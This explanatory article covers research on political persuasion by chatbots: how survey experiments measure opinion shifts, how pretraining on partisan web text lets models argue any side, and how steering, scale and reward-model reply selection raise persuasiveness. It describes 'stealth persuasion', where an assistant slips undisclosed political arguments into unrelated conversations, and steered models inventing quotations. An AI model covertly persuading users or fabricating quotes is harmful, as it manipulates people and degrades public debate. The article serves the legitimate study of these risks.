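# Why chatbots trained on internet text argue politics fluently, and the risks for public debate

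## What does it mean for a chatbot to argue politics, and how is persuasion measured?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language, including about politics. A user who asks for the case for or against a higher minimum wage gets several paragraphs of reasons, figures and answers to objections within seconds. Campaigns have begun to use such programs to exchange text messages with voters, and some people ask chatbots their own political questions. Researchers have settled on a fairly standard kind of experiment to measure whether the text changes what people think, which is a separate question from how well it reads.

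### From a language model to a chatbot

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, are mostly short words or parts of longer ones. After "The government should raise the minimum", the token "wage" gets a high probability, "age" a lower one and "giraffe" almost none. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 of these steps.

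The probabilities come from *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. Developers collect an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and have the model repeatedly predict the next token. After each prediction, a training algorithm compares it with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) to make the correct token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. Given a question about immigration, it may well answer, but it may also add five more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

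*Post-training* teaches the base model to behave like an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers chosen by the developers. In reinforcement learning, the developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones, often using a *reward model*, a second model that scores candidate answers. The score usually reflects what human judges prefer, but it can reflect anything a researcher can measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted a dozen or more replies and sent the one with the highest score.

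An operator can also shape a chatbot's behavior without any training, by using a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation that the user normally does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the Claude apps start every conversation with one, which supplies up-to-date information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model and leaves others unpublished, including those for chats with web search turned on. A system prompt takes minutes to change and can be very short. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, one instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible.

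A user therefore talks to a system with several parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. A persuasion experiment tests one such system under one set of instructions, and the same model may produce a different result with a different system prompt.

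Saying that a chatbot "argues" is shorthand. A person who argues usually believes something and wants someone else to believe it, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can believe or want anything. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) avoid this dispute by asking where persuasive-looking text comes from. They name three possible sources, none of which requires the model to hold an opinion: people persuading one another in the pretraining text, rewards for persuasive answers during post-training, and instructions in the conversation itself.

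### Fluency, persuasion and public influence

The claims that chatbots write good political prose, that they change minds, and that they swing elections each need their own evidence, but people easily infer each claim from the one before it.

Fluency is a property of the text, so a reader can judge whether an argument is clear, relevant and well organised, and even rate how persuasive it seems, without changing their mind. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on raters' impressions of how persuasive a message was when it assessed the risks of its o1 model. They note that earlier research on political messages found that such impressions rarely match the messages' effects on opinion. One likely reason is that raters are guessing how other people will respond, and their estimates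 are too high when they already agree with the message.

Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that works through someone's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. They define manipulation as the covert kind that exploits weaknesses in that thinking. Because persuasion is a change in the person, showing it requires measuring people's opinions and comparing them with those of people who did not get the message.

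Public influence is a change across a whole population, so it depends on how many people a message reaches as well as how strongly it persuades them. Chen and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a conversation moves the people who have it by 9 points on a 100-point scale, and 2% of voters have one. Average opinion in the electorate then moves by 0.18 points. If half of that wears off before polling day, 0.09 points remain, and a rival campaign with an equally good chatbot may cancel those. Changing someone's opinion about the minimum wage also doesn't necessarily change their vote. But small effects can matter when an election is close, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

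People worried about AI persuasion before researchers measured it. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable news-style paragraphs, partly for fear of misuse. Its much larger successor, GPT-3 (2020), made mass-produced propaganda look practical. At that stage people feared that propaganda would become cheap and plentiful. Jones and Bergen cite a 2023 paper by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, who expected cheap text to draw new groups into influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them. Many early experiments had people read a single AI-written message. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers turned to conversations, and in 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a trial in which people discussed conspiracy theories with a chatbot. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues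 ran a larger trial with 19 models and 707 political issues, while Hause Lin and colleagues studied support for election candidates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, tested AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers. Later in 2026 Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people an assistant to use for weeks.

### The standard experiment

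Most of these trials are survey experiments, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* defines as experiments within a survey, in which respondents are randomly assigned to different versions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so a later difference between them reflects the versions they got, plus some random noise.

The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual sequence. British adults passed a short writing test and read a consent form saying that they might talk to an AI model. The software assigned each of them a political issue, and they rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. The treated group then chatted for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position. Each turn was one message from the participant and one reply. Afterwards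 everyone rated the same statements again, and the survey ended with an explanation of the study.

If the control group did nothing while the others chatted, any difference between the groups might come from the novelty of talking to a machine. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Chen and colleagues showed theirs a video unrelated to the issue.

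With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Neutral conversation | 50 | 51 | +1 |

The *persuasive effect* is 10 − 1 = 9 percentage points, usually written 9 pp. The control group's one-point rise represents the change that would have happened anyway, for example because people had a few minutes to think about the idea. The final ratings alone give the same answer here, 60 − 51 = 9, because both groups began at 50. If chance had put slightly more supportive people in the treated group, so that its rating rose from 52 to 62, the final ratings would differ by 11 points, but two of those points would have been there from the start. Researchers use the first rating to correct for such starting differences.

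Researchers also report how much chance could have shifted the estimate. With 1,000 people in each group and opinions spread as widely as they often are (a standard deviation of 30 points, explained below), comparing final ratings alone would give an estimate of 9 pp with a *95% confidence interval* of about 6.4 to 11.6. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Correcting for people's first ratings also makes the estimate more precise. When first and second ratings agree closely, with a correlation of 0.8, the correction shrinks the margin from 2.6 points either way to about 1.6.

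Asking people the same question twice may distort their answers, because some like to look consistent and others may feel that a change is expected of them. Scott Clifford and two co-authors concluded in 2021 that the practice does little harm and recommended it. But *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, a later paper, objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

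### Points, standard deviations and shares of people

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results to *standard deviations* (SD). The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average. If it is 30 points in the example above, the nine-point shift is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30 SD. On an issue where people agree more and the standard deviation is only 18 points, the same shift is 0.50 SD. An effect can therefore be larger in standard deviations because opinions were less spread out to begin with, even if the chatbot argued no better.

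"Percentage points" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In most of these studies it means points on the 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Elsewhere it means a change in the share of people on one side of a question, and the two measures can differ widely. If 100 people all start at 45, just below the midpoint, a nine-point shift moves them all to 54, and the share in favour rises from 0 to 100%. If they all start at 20, the same shift moves them to 29, and the share in favour stays at zero.

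The gap is smaller in real data, but it remains. Velez and colleagues describe the effect of one openly persuasive conversation as 0.36 standard deviations, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points of support in an imagined ballot. A five-point scale spans four points, so 0.49 points is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 21-point figure comes from only one of their three questions and counts neutral respondents as votes against.

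Relative changes can also mislead. If a new system prompt raises an effect from 9 pp to 12 pp, the chatbot has become "33% more persuasive", but opinion has moved only three more points. Results also depend on participants' starting views. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against the view each participant already held, whereas the 2025 trials of Hackenburg and colleagues fixed the position in advance, so some participants already agreed with it. Someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can move at most ten points further toward the chatbot's position.

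### How far the results travel

Random assignment reliably measures how much a particular conversation changes the views of the people who take part in it. Most of the doubts are about whether the result holds for other people and in other settings.

The participants are paid volunteers from online survey panels, who earned about £12 an hour in the 2026 contest with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people who would never opt in to such a conversation may respond differently. In the 2025 trials, participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, yet the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which is some evidence that the fee was not all that held their attention. Still, someone taking a paid survey is probably a more patient listener than someone who opened a chatbot for help with another task.

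The researchers also choose the subject and guarantee that the conversation takes place. They test *overt persuasion*, in which the chatbot openly argues for a position on a set topic. Velez and colleagues observe that this design measures the effect of persuasive conversations that may seldom happen in everyday use, so it could overstate chatbots' influence. They add that it could also understate that influence, because participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a real assistant knows its user and could return to a subject for weeks, perhaps through *stealth persuasion*, in which it slips undisclosed arguments into conversations about other things.

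The second rating usually comes minutes after the chat, while the arguments are fresh. Some teams ask again later, after a month in the 2025 trials, five weeks in the work of Chen and colleagues, and five to ten months for the opinion questions in the contest with human experts. But some participants drop out before the follow-up. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 of the 5,198 participants answered again, so about a third were missing. If the people who drop out of the treated group differ from those who drop out of the control group, the comparison is biased.

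The oldest objection is that participants work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by repeating five well-known political science designs with more than 12,000 respondents. Telling a random subset what the study was meant to show did not change the results, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected had no consistent effect. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays a less reassuring explanation from a researcher named Sood, that respondents may fail to give the expected answers because they are hardly reading.

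Neither finding applies straightforwardly to chatbots. The older experiments used material such as a short news article, and a participant who saw one version could not easily guess what the others said. A chatbot that argues one side of an issue for nine minutes makes its purpose obvious, and someone who keeps typing replies to it is unlikely to be inattentive. Participants might also change their answers out of politeness to a conversation partner, even though a line telling them the study's hypothesis did not have that effect in the earlier work. The best evidence against this comes from the long follow-ups. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a shift still visible months later is hard to explain by inattentive answers or a wish to please. But the lasting shift was much smaller than the one they measured straight after the chat, so a wish to please could still account for part of the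 initial shift.

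## How does learning to predict web text produce political argument on every side?

The persuasion trials depend on a model that will argue whichever side the researchers assign, on hundreds of issues, without a script. The usual explanation starts with pretraining. The web is full of people arguing for incompatible things, and to predict their text well, a program has to learn how each kind of writer tends to continue. The math behind this is simple, and since 2025 several teams have found something like it inside working models. It is less clear how much of a chatbot's skill at argument this explains.

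### What a model gains from knowing the side

During pretraining, the training algorithm scores each prediction by the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers call this score the *loss*:

loss = −ln(probability assigned to the actual next token)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the loss is measured in *nats*. The loss is 0 if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Training lowers the average loss.

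Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "Raising the minimum wage would", supporters of a rise write "help" 80% of the time and "hurt" 20% of the time, while opponents do the reverse. The training text contains equal numbers of both. A model that doesn't distinguish the sides does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 0.69 nats whichever word appears. A model that distinguishes the sides gives the likelier word 0.8. Its loss is 0.22 nats when that word appears and 1.61 when it doesn't, which averages 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. The gain is only 0.19 nats on one word, but such gains add up because the writer's side affects many words in a political article and training uses trillions of tokens.

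Few texts announce their side, so the model has to work from clues. The best prediction is then a mixture:

p("help") = p(supporter) × 0.8 + p(opponent) × 0.2

where p(supporter) and p(opponent) are the chances that each sort of person wrote the text so far. If the previous paragraph contains the phrase "job creators", and 90% of the people who write that are opponents, "help" should get 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The average loss falls to 0.57 nats, so one phrase secures more than half of the possible gain.

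*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) extends the same formula from two sides to a whole range of possible authors. Authors differ in their beliefs, goals and moods, and each difference that affects their wording is worth tracking, as is the audience. An economist's testimony and a union leaflet may both favour a higher minimum wage but continue quite differently after the same five words.

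A model "infers" a writer's side only in the sense that its internal numbers differ between supporters' texts and opponents' texts in a way that improves its predictions. It doesn't have to form anything like an opinion about the writer.

The mixture also explains why generated text tends to stick to one side. Given a prompt with no clues, the model in the example is as likely to write "help" as "hurt". Once it has written "help", the chance that a supporter is writing rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second word that favours supporters just as strongly raises it to 0.94. An early word picked more or less at random can therefore settle the direction of a whole essay. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) points out that a language model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that information about the speaker builds up as it generates each token.

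### Does it happen in practice?

Andreas built a small artificial dataset to imitate the conflicting views on the web. Each document was a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed everything in both, even where the sets contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these lists, without labels showing which type of author wrote each one. The lists it generated contradicted one another, but most were internally consistent. Of these generated lists, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. A simple formula could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal numbers partway through a list. When Andreas started the network with those numbers set to their average for the first type, it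 produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

Product reviews are a more natural case, because reviewers disagree and each usually sticks to one opinion. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high value made the network write praise, and fixing it at a low value made it write complaints.

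*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) extends the idea from single authors to groups. Outlets such as the BBC and the *New York Times* share many beliefs and habits of style, so what a model learns from one helps it predict the other. If political camps work the same way, a model could apply a camp's way of arguing to an issue even if its training text includes little from that camp on the issue.

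Researchers have tried telling models where ordinary web text comes from, because a page's address often reveals a good deal about its writer. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and put the address in front of 90% of the texts. These models predicted the text better from early in training. Labels for topic or quality made no clear difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that scrambled addresses work as well as readable ones. A scrambled address can only mark which texts belong together, so the benefit seems to come from grouping texts with something in common.

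The results don't all agree. In that second set of experiments, topic labels also helped, but *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) cites earlier work in which adding such metadata didn't lower the pretraining loss. This null result is hard to interpret, because a few hundred words of an article may already provide as much information as its web address. None of these experiments sorted texts by politics, so they support the general principle more than its political application.

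### How a prompt sets the side

A base model treats a prompt as the beginning of a document. The author is more likely to oppose a higher minimum wage if the heading is "From the Chamber of Commerce newsletter" than if it is "From the union newsletter". In the invented example, if the Chamber of Commerce heading raises the chance of an opponent to 95%, the probability of "help" drops to 0.23, and the words that follow keep it low.

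A chatbot can also follow a direct instruction, such as "argue against raising the minimum wage", because post-training trains it to carry out requests. According to Kang and colleagues, a base model adopts a personality that suits the context, whereas post-training is meant to produce one consistent assistant's voice. They compared base and post-trained versions of seven open models on five collections of conversations. The post-trained versions predicted their own text very well and human text much less well, while the base versions predicted both about equally well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) hypothesizes that post-training assembles the assistant's voice from fragments of many people's writing.

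A prompt doesn't have to mention a political side. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) used survey answers from 3,880 Czech respondents to write a short self-description for each person in Czech, with details such as age, education, district and income. Each description ended with an unfinished sentence about how the person had voted in 2021. Four OpenAI models assigned a probability to each party, and the combined totals came close to the official result. The models' training data ran past the election and could have included news reports of the result, so the researchers queried the models separately to gauge what information about it they already contained.

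A model's simulated survey totals can be close to the real ones even when it imitates individuals poorly. Neruda and colleagues cite work by James Bisbee and others, who found that simulated survey answers vary much less than real ones. A prompt that names a political camp will probably produce something near the camp's typical argument, which may omit its members' more unusual beliefs.

### How much political text there is

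A model can learn to argue every side only if political argument is common in its training data and comes from more than one camp. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026) for three open models whose developers published their data. They drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from each dataset, excluding sections of code and mathematics and anything not in English. Two mid-sized language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), policy positions and one-sided coverage. If one model labelled a document partisan and the other neutral, it counted as partisan.

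| Dataset | Use | Documents classified | Left- or right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 473,837 | 6.0% |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 188,107 | 4.9% |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 4.5% |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 174,849 | 6.2% |
| SFT mix | Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 144,927 | 2.6% |
| DPO mix | Preference training of Olmo 3 | 223,736 | 2.3% |

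The average is 5.4% for the pretraining datasets and about 2.5% for the post-training ones. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, but both are numerous. In the sample from the Pile, Ceron and colleagues found 459 documents in favour of tighter immigration limits and 533 against. They also found 1,061 in favour of stronger environmental protection and 313 against.

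The left and right mostly write about the same topics. In Dolma 3, sixteen of the left's twenty most common topics are also among the right's top twenty. Across the datasets, both sides cover how the federal government works, climate protection and relations with China. Documents on minority rights, gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing are more typical of the left, while the right's more distinctive topics include taxation, markets, net neutrality, Christianity, gun laws and the legal aspects of abortion. On shared topics, the likely continuation of the same opening words depends on the writer's side, so a model learns to tell the sides apart as it learns to predict the text. A model can also learn one side's case from a topic that only that side writes about, but such a topic offers less practice in distinguishing the two.

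Dolma 3's full name gives its size as 6 trillion tokens. If six per cent of that is political, the corpus contains roughly 360 billion tokens of political text, of which about 130 billion would be right-leaning. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 2,000 years to read the right-leaning share. The estimate assumes that political documents are as long as others and that the sample represents the whole corpus. The second assumption is slightly wrong, because the sample omits code and mathematics. If those make up a tenth of the tokens and contain no politics, the political total falls to 324 billion.

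Classification errors could matter more. On a test set of news articles, the method missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, which would make the count too low. It also labelled 14% of neutral articles partisan. That rate must be far lower on recipes and product pages, because only 6% of all documents were labelled partisan. But mislabelling even 2% of neutral documents would account for about a third of the partisan documents counted. The evidence therefore supports an estimate about as precise as "a few hundred billion tokens".

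Other estimates of political text differ in what they count. The "neutral" label covers even-handed political writing as well as recipes, and when Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, about 2% fell into a cluster on government and elections. *OBELICS* (2023), which describes an earlier web dataset, sorted 100,000 random web documents by vocabulary and put politics at 6.35%, whether or not a document took sides. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that sites whose audiences lean strongly toward one American party supply 31.0% of tokens in the FineWeb dataset, up from 27.7% in 2020. That figure is much larger, but it classifies websites by the people who share their links, so a football report on a partisan site counts too. The paper offers a possible reason for the rise, which is that about 7% of strongly partisan sites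 block OpenAI's web crawler, compared with 18.5% of sites with balanced audiences, but it does not claim that the blocking caused the change.

### What researchers find inside models

If models track a writer's political side, their internal numbers should contain some trace of it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers that a researcher fits to predict a label, such as the author's party. If the probe predicts the label well on texts that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information about the label. The weights also define a *direction* in which the researcher can shift the activations to see whether the model's output changes.

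Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three small chat models to generate a statement by each of the 552 members of one US Congress, including the president. They fitted linear probes to predict a standard ideology score that political scientists calculate from each politician's voting record. The best probe in each model ranked unseen politicians in nearly the right order, with correlations of about 0.85, and non-linear probes did hardly any better. The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets when the models imitated those outlets, with a correlation of about 0.80 in one model, which suggests that the probes had captured something broader than a list of politicians.

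But the prompts contained each politician's name, so a model could have relied on what it had learned about that person. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, instead had the model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct process 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023, one at a time. In the model's first few layers, probes could barely separate the parties. The signal strengthened through the middle layers, and at layer 18 of 32 a probe reached an *AUC* of 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet had a 94.5% chance of scoring as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing would give 50%. On tweets that weren't used to fit the probe, the AUC was 0.935.

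When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time, so the activations held far more partisan information than its direct answers showed. If tweets by the same politician appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe may also have learned some personal writing habits, which would inflate its score.

Tam then pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 prompts. Given a prompt about a $15 minimum wage, the model pushed left described an Economic Policy Institute study showing gains for about 41 million workers. Pushed right, it described a Cato Institute study putting the cost at about $1,200 a year per family. It completed "Medicare for All would" with fairer coverage for everyone when pushed left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. Completions of some prompts without obvious politics changed too.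 Asked for good places to move to, the model listed Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right, but its advice on home energy didn't change.

The push also produced quotations that appear to be invented, attributed to real people who were usually from the appropriate political camp. One completion quoted Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, warning about a tax increase "in the range of 20–30%", but Tam could find no such statement by him.

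The method has limits. Pushing the model in either direction produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, pushing it left produced a warning against the idea, attributed to Barack Obama, while pushing it right produced a defence of its legality. Removing the partisan component made the description of Bernie Sanders neutral but left the Medicare answer sounding conservative. Tam studied one small model and presents the results mainly through examples, which show that the direction affects output but not how reliably.

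A single line from left to right is also a simplification. When Tam broke the direction into narrower components, five of the ten most heavily weighted were recognisable party themes. One responded to Republican complaints about immigration enforcement, censorship and the tax authorities, and another to Democratic writing on voting rights. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that one axis mixes separate ideas. In Llama 3 8B, for example, statements favouring free markets, which they class as right-wing, partly overlapped with statements favouring civil liberty, which they class as left-wing. They instead steered eight models along separate economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, also shifted models'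 answers to a political questionnaire in languages other than English, including Turkish, Slovenian and French.

These researchers altered activations directly, which ordinary users can't do. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instead used ordinary system prompts, telling eight models to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They then measured how the activations for some 9,500 common words related to one another. In Llama 3.1 8B with no instruction, how "liberal" a word was had almost no correlation with how "good" it was (0.02). The correlation rose to 0.75 under the liberal prompt, and was about as strong in the opposite direction under the conservative one. Less obvious associations also shifted. "Collective" moved closer to "strong" and "successful" under the liberal prompt, and "hard" moved closer to "good" under the conservative one.

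A one-line instruction therefore changes which ideas go together as well as which slogans appear, and an argument depends on those connections. The changes were similar across the eight models. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained simpler word models separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. They compared the differences between the liberal and conservative models with the differences between the two prompts and found an average correlation of 0.64. This is the most direct link so far between the sides a chatbot can take and the way real partisans write.

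### What is shown and what is inferred

The loss formula and the training procedure are documented. Wherever two sides write differently, information about which side is writing must lower the loss, and the steering experiments show that partisan information inside a model can change what it writes. But it is an inference that models acquired this information from political text during pretraining because it improved their predictions. Kim, Tam and Kozlowski and their colleagues all studied post-trained models, so their results don't distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that models' stances on eight policy issues closely track those of the documents they trained on, but they describe the link as associative, and their finding concerns which positions a model favours more than how well it argues.

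To test whether exposure to political text causes this fluency, researchers could train two models from scratch, one on an ordinary corpus and the other on the same corpus with the political text replaced by an equal amount of other text. Both models would then go through the same post-training, also without politics, and argue the same issues before human judges and in persuasion trials. A third model, trained with only one side's text removed, would show whether a model can reconstruct a case it has hardly ever seen. If the skill depends on exposure, that model should argue the missing side noticeably worse.

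Nobody appears to have published such a run for political text. Ceron and colleagues leave the effect of modifying the training data to future work. A run would be expensive, and the text would be difficult to filter. By the estimate above, a filter that missed a quarter of the partisan documents in Dolma 3 would leave about 90 billion tokens of them. A stricter filter would start to remove history, law and economics, so any loss of skill might come from missing knowledge of those subjects.

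### Could reasoning and knowledge matter more?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it explains good argument. The case for a higher minimum wage requires facts about pay, prices and employment, and some reasoning about how employers respond. A model that had learned economics from textbooks and reasoning from mathematics might make that case without training on a single opinion column, much as a lawyer can argue a brief in an unfamiliar field. Political text would then supply little more than the tone.

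Tam's invented quotations count against the strong form of this view. The model matched a politician to the right side and a plausible line of attack but got the facts wrong, which is what learned associations between people, camps and phrases would produce, rather than accurate knowledge and sound reasoning. The match that Kozlowski and colleagues found with partisan writing also suggests learned associations. But both findings concern framing and the choice of authorities. They don't show that the resulting arguments are good, and an argument that rests on a made-up quotation is a bad one.

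The two explanations are also hard to separate, because opinion columns contain facts and economics textbooks discuss the minimum wage. Exposure probably accounts for the range of positions a chatbot can take and for which considerations it puts first on each side. Knowledge and reasoning probably matter more for whether the argument is coherent, especially on a subject few people have written about.

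Invented subjects are a good test of whether a model can do more than imitate existing arguments, since there are none to imitate. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Bialy asked seven models to apply two rival theories of justice to a society of sentient geometric shapes. John Rawls allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, while Robert Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they acquire fairly. One model handled the task with some sophistication, while others gave confused or generic answers. The training data for all seven presumably included many discussions of Rawls and Nozick, so exposure to the theories can't by itself explain why some models applied them so much better than others.

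## What makes one model more persuasive than another?

Any current chatbot can write a case for either side of a familiar political question, but some change more minds than others. A model might be more persuasive because it is larger, because its developers trained it differently, because the operator gave it better instructions, or because it has more information about the person it is talking to. The UK trials that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025 tested all four in one design. They provide most of the evidence on this question, although some later experiments produced conflicting results.

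### How the UK trials separated the factors

The trials collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Three studies ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The first compared 13 models of very different sizes, the second tested ways of training a model to persuade, and the third compared four commercial models that were recent at the time. The first round of conversations used ten issues from opinion polls. Later rounds drew on 697 more, from healthcare to defence, balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning positions.

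For each conversation, the software randomly chose which model the participant would talk to and which of eight persuasion strategies the model's prompt described. In many conversations, it also randomly chose whether the model had extra persuasion training and whether it received information about the participant. This lets researchers study one factor while the others vary. For example, to estimate what a strategy adds, they compare everyone whose chatbot used it with everyone whose chatbot got only a basic instruction, regardless of the model or issue.

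This design can show that GPT-4o persuades people more than Grok-3 does, but not why, because the two models differ in size, training data and post-training.

### More computing power

Hackenburg and colleagues measured model size by *effective compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations in pretraining. For the open models, this is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10²³ operations.

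Across all the models without persuasive training, each tenfold increase in compute went with an extra 1.59 percentage points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among the open models that the researchers had turned into chatbots themselves, which give a cleaner comparison because each was trained on the same 100,000 example dialogues. The largest of these took about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold steps, so the fitted line predicts a gap of about 6.8 points between them.

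Scale matters less to anyone choosing among leading commercial models. For models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimated gain in persuasion was 0.32 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which is too wide to show whether scale helped. The researchers also had to rely on outside estimates of how much compute these models took.

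Each further gain of 1.59 percentage points (pp) in persuasive effect requires ten times as much compute as the one before. If this trend holds, using a hundred times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would add 3.19 pp to an effect of about 10.6 pp. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.62 pp and the March 2025 version by 11.76 pp, and a direct comparison put the gap at 3.50 pp. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.51 pp) and Grok-3 (9.05 pp), which are probably much larger models.

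Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o to post-training, since both are thought to be the same size. That is the most likely explanation, but they couldn't observe what OpenAI had changed, so they also ran their own training to make models more persuasive.

### Training a model to persuade

The simplest method was supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. This increased persuasion by 0.26 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

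The researchers got better results with a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, which picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. On the two open models, this added 2.32 percentage points to a baseline persuasive effect of 7.3 points. In the preprint of the same work by Hackenburg and colleagues, the smaller model's effect was about 6 points without the reward model and 9 with it, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

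That comparison has worried people because a model with 8 billion parameters can run on a good laptop, beyond the reach of any company's safeguards. But in this experiment, a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model, picked the small model's replies. Someone who wanted to avoid commercial systems entirely would have to train an open model to pick them, and the trials didn't test how well that works.

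A little statistics shows what the method depends on. Suppose the true effects of the possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the judge's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the true effects. Picking the judge's favourite of 12 replies then gains, on average:

gain per turn = 1.63 × *r* × *s*

With 20 replies the multiplier rises only to 1.87, so generating more replies helps less than using a better reward model or making the replies more varied. For commercial models, the reward model added an average of only 0.63 pp to a baseline of 9.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which may have left the reward model less to choose between. They also had it choose only among replies that followed the same strategy, and think that letting it choose across strategies would gain more.

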